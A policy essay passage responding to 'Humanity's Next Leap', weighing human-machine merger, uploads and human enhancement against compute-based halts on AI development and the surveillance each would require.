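*Humanity's Next Leap*, the Hyperdimensional essay from early 2024, prefers fusion with machines because, it argues, any hard limit on AI would need too much force. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, so governments would have to be ready to use violence anywhere in the world to control it. The alternatives would be to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all.

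This is a good argument against trying to recall a model that people have already downloaded. Preventing a new one is easier, because training takes so much hardware. A run on 50,000 H100 chips uses about 35 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes, and inspectors can find a building like that without reading anyone's messages.

The argument gets stronger over time, though. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the same model would need only about 200 chips after five years. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come close to today's best. Governments would have to inspect more and smaller sites every year, or restrict research into better methods, which would mean watching researchers. So a short halt seems possible without unprecedented surveillance, but a permanent one might require it.

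Merger doesn't avoid this problem. An AI that could help someone design a weapon is no safer when it is connected to that person's brain, and other people could still run it without connecting it to a brain. To stop misuse, a government would have to monitor what passed between the brain and the machine, which is far more intrusive than inspecting a data centre. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that once a model is in direct contact with people's neurons, regulating it may seem more like regulating thought. If so, people who think limits will eventually be needed should want them in place before anyone merges. The essay predicts that limits will be needed, but doesn't say when or what kind.

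Uploads would require even more control. To stop them from copying themselves so many times that wages collapse, or from using their copies to win elections, governments would have to know which minds were running on computers everywhere.

The essay predicts that people who merge will outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and concludes that government will probably also have to protect people who opt out. The government's unaugmented officials would then have to tax or restrain people far cleverer than they are, the same enforcement problem that Korinek's options face.

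Milder kinds of merger would need much less control. The essay mostly discusses wearable devices, and a headband that reads its wearer's mood hardly threatens anyone. But such a device also does little to help people match artificial minds, and the essay admits that nobody knows whether any technology will let people keep pace. If none does, people who gave up limits on AI in exchange for merger will have neither those limits nor a way to keep up.

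### Enhancing people to make better decisions

People often use "keeping up with AI" to mean both doing a job as well as AI does and understanding AI well enough to decide what to do about it. *Humanity's Next Leap* moves between these meanings, recommending augmentation both to cope with a flood of new information and to avoid losing humanity's primacy. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them, and want enhancement to help people make better decisions, not to compete with AI.

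Competing with machines requires enhanced people to outperform them and stay ahead as they improve, whereas making better decisions only requires fewer mistakes than people would have made otherwise, for example in judging whether a safety test proves what a company says it does. A few hundred enhanced researchers might be enough for that, and everyone else could benefit without having an implant or choosing an embryo. People who refused enhancement would lose much less than they would in a race for jobs.

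These researchers would still have to be ready before the important decisions are made. A child selected as an embryo today needs about 20 years to grow up and several more to learn the field, so the child could help only if a halt lasted at least 25 years. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could end as soon as the new agency had its rules in place. Implants might help adults sooner, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that research into how the brain stores knowledge could give AI developers useful ideas before anyone had finished the implant. Their plan therefore depends on a halt, and they say enhancement is no substitute for one.

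Cleverer people may also use their abilities to benefit themselves. Everyone else would have to rely on advice they couldn't fully check, much as they would with an artificial mind, though the gap in ability would probably be smaller. They could choose enhanced advisers with opposing interests to check one another's work, and leave the decisions to people they can vote out.
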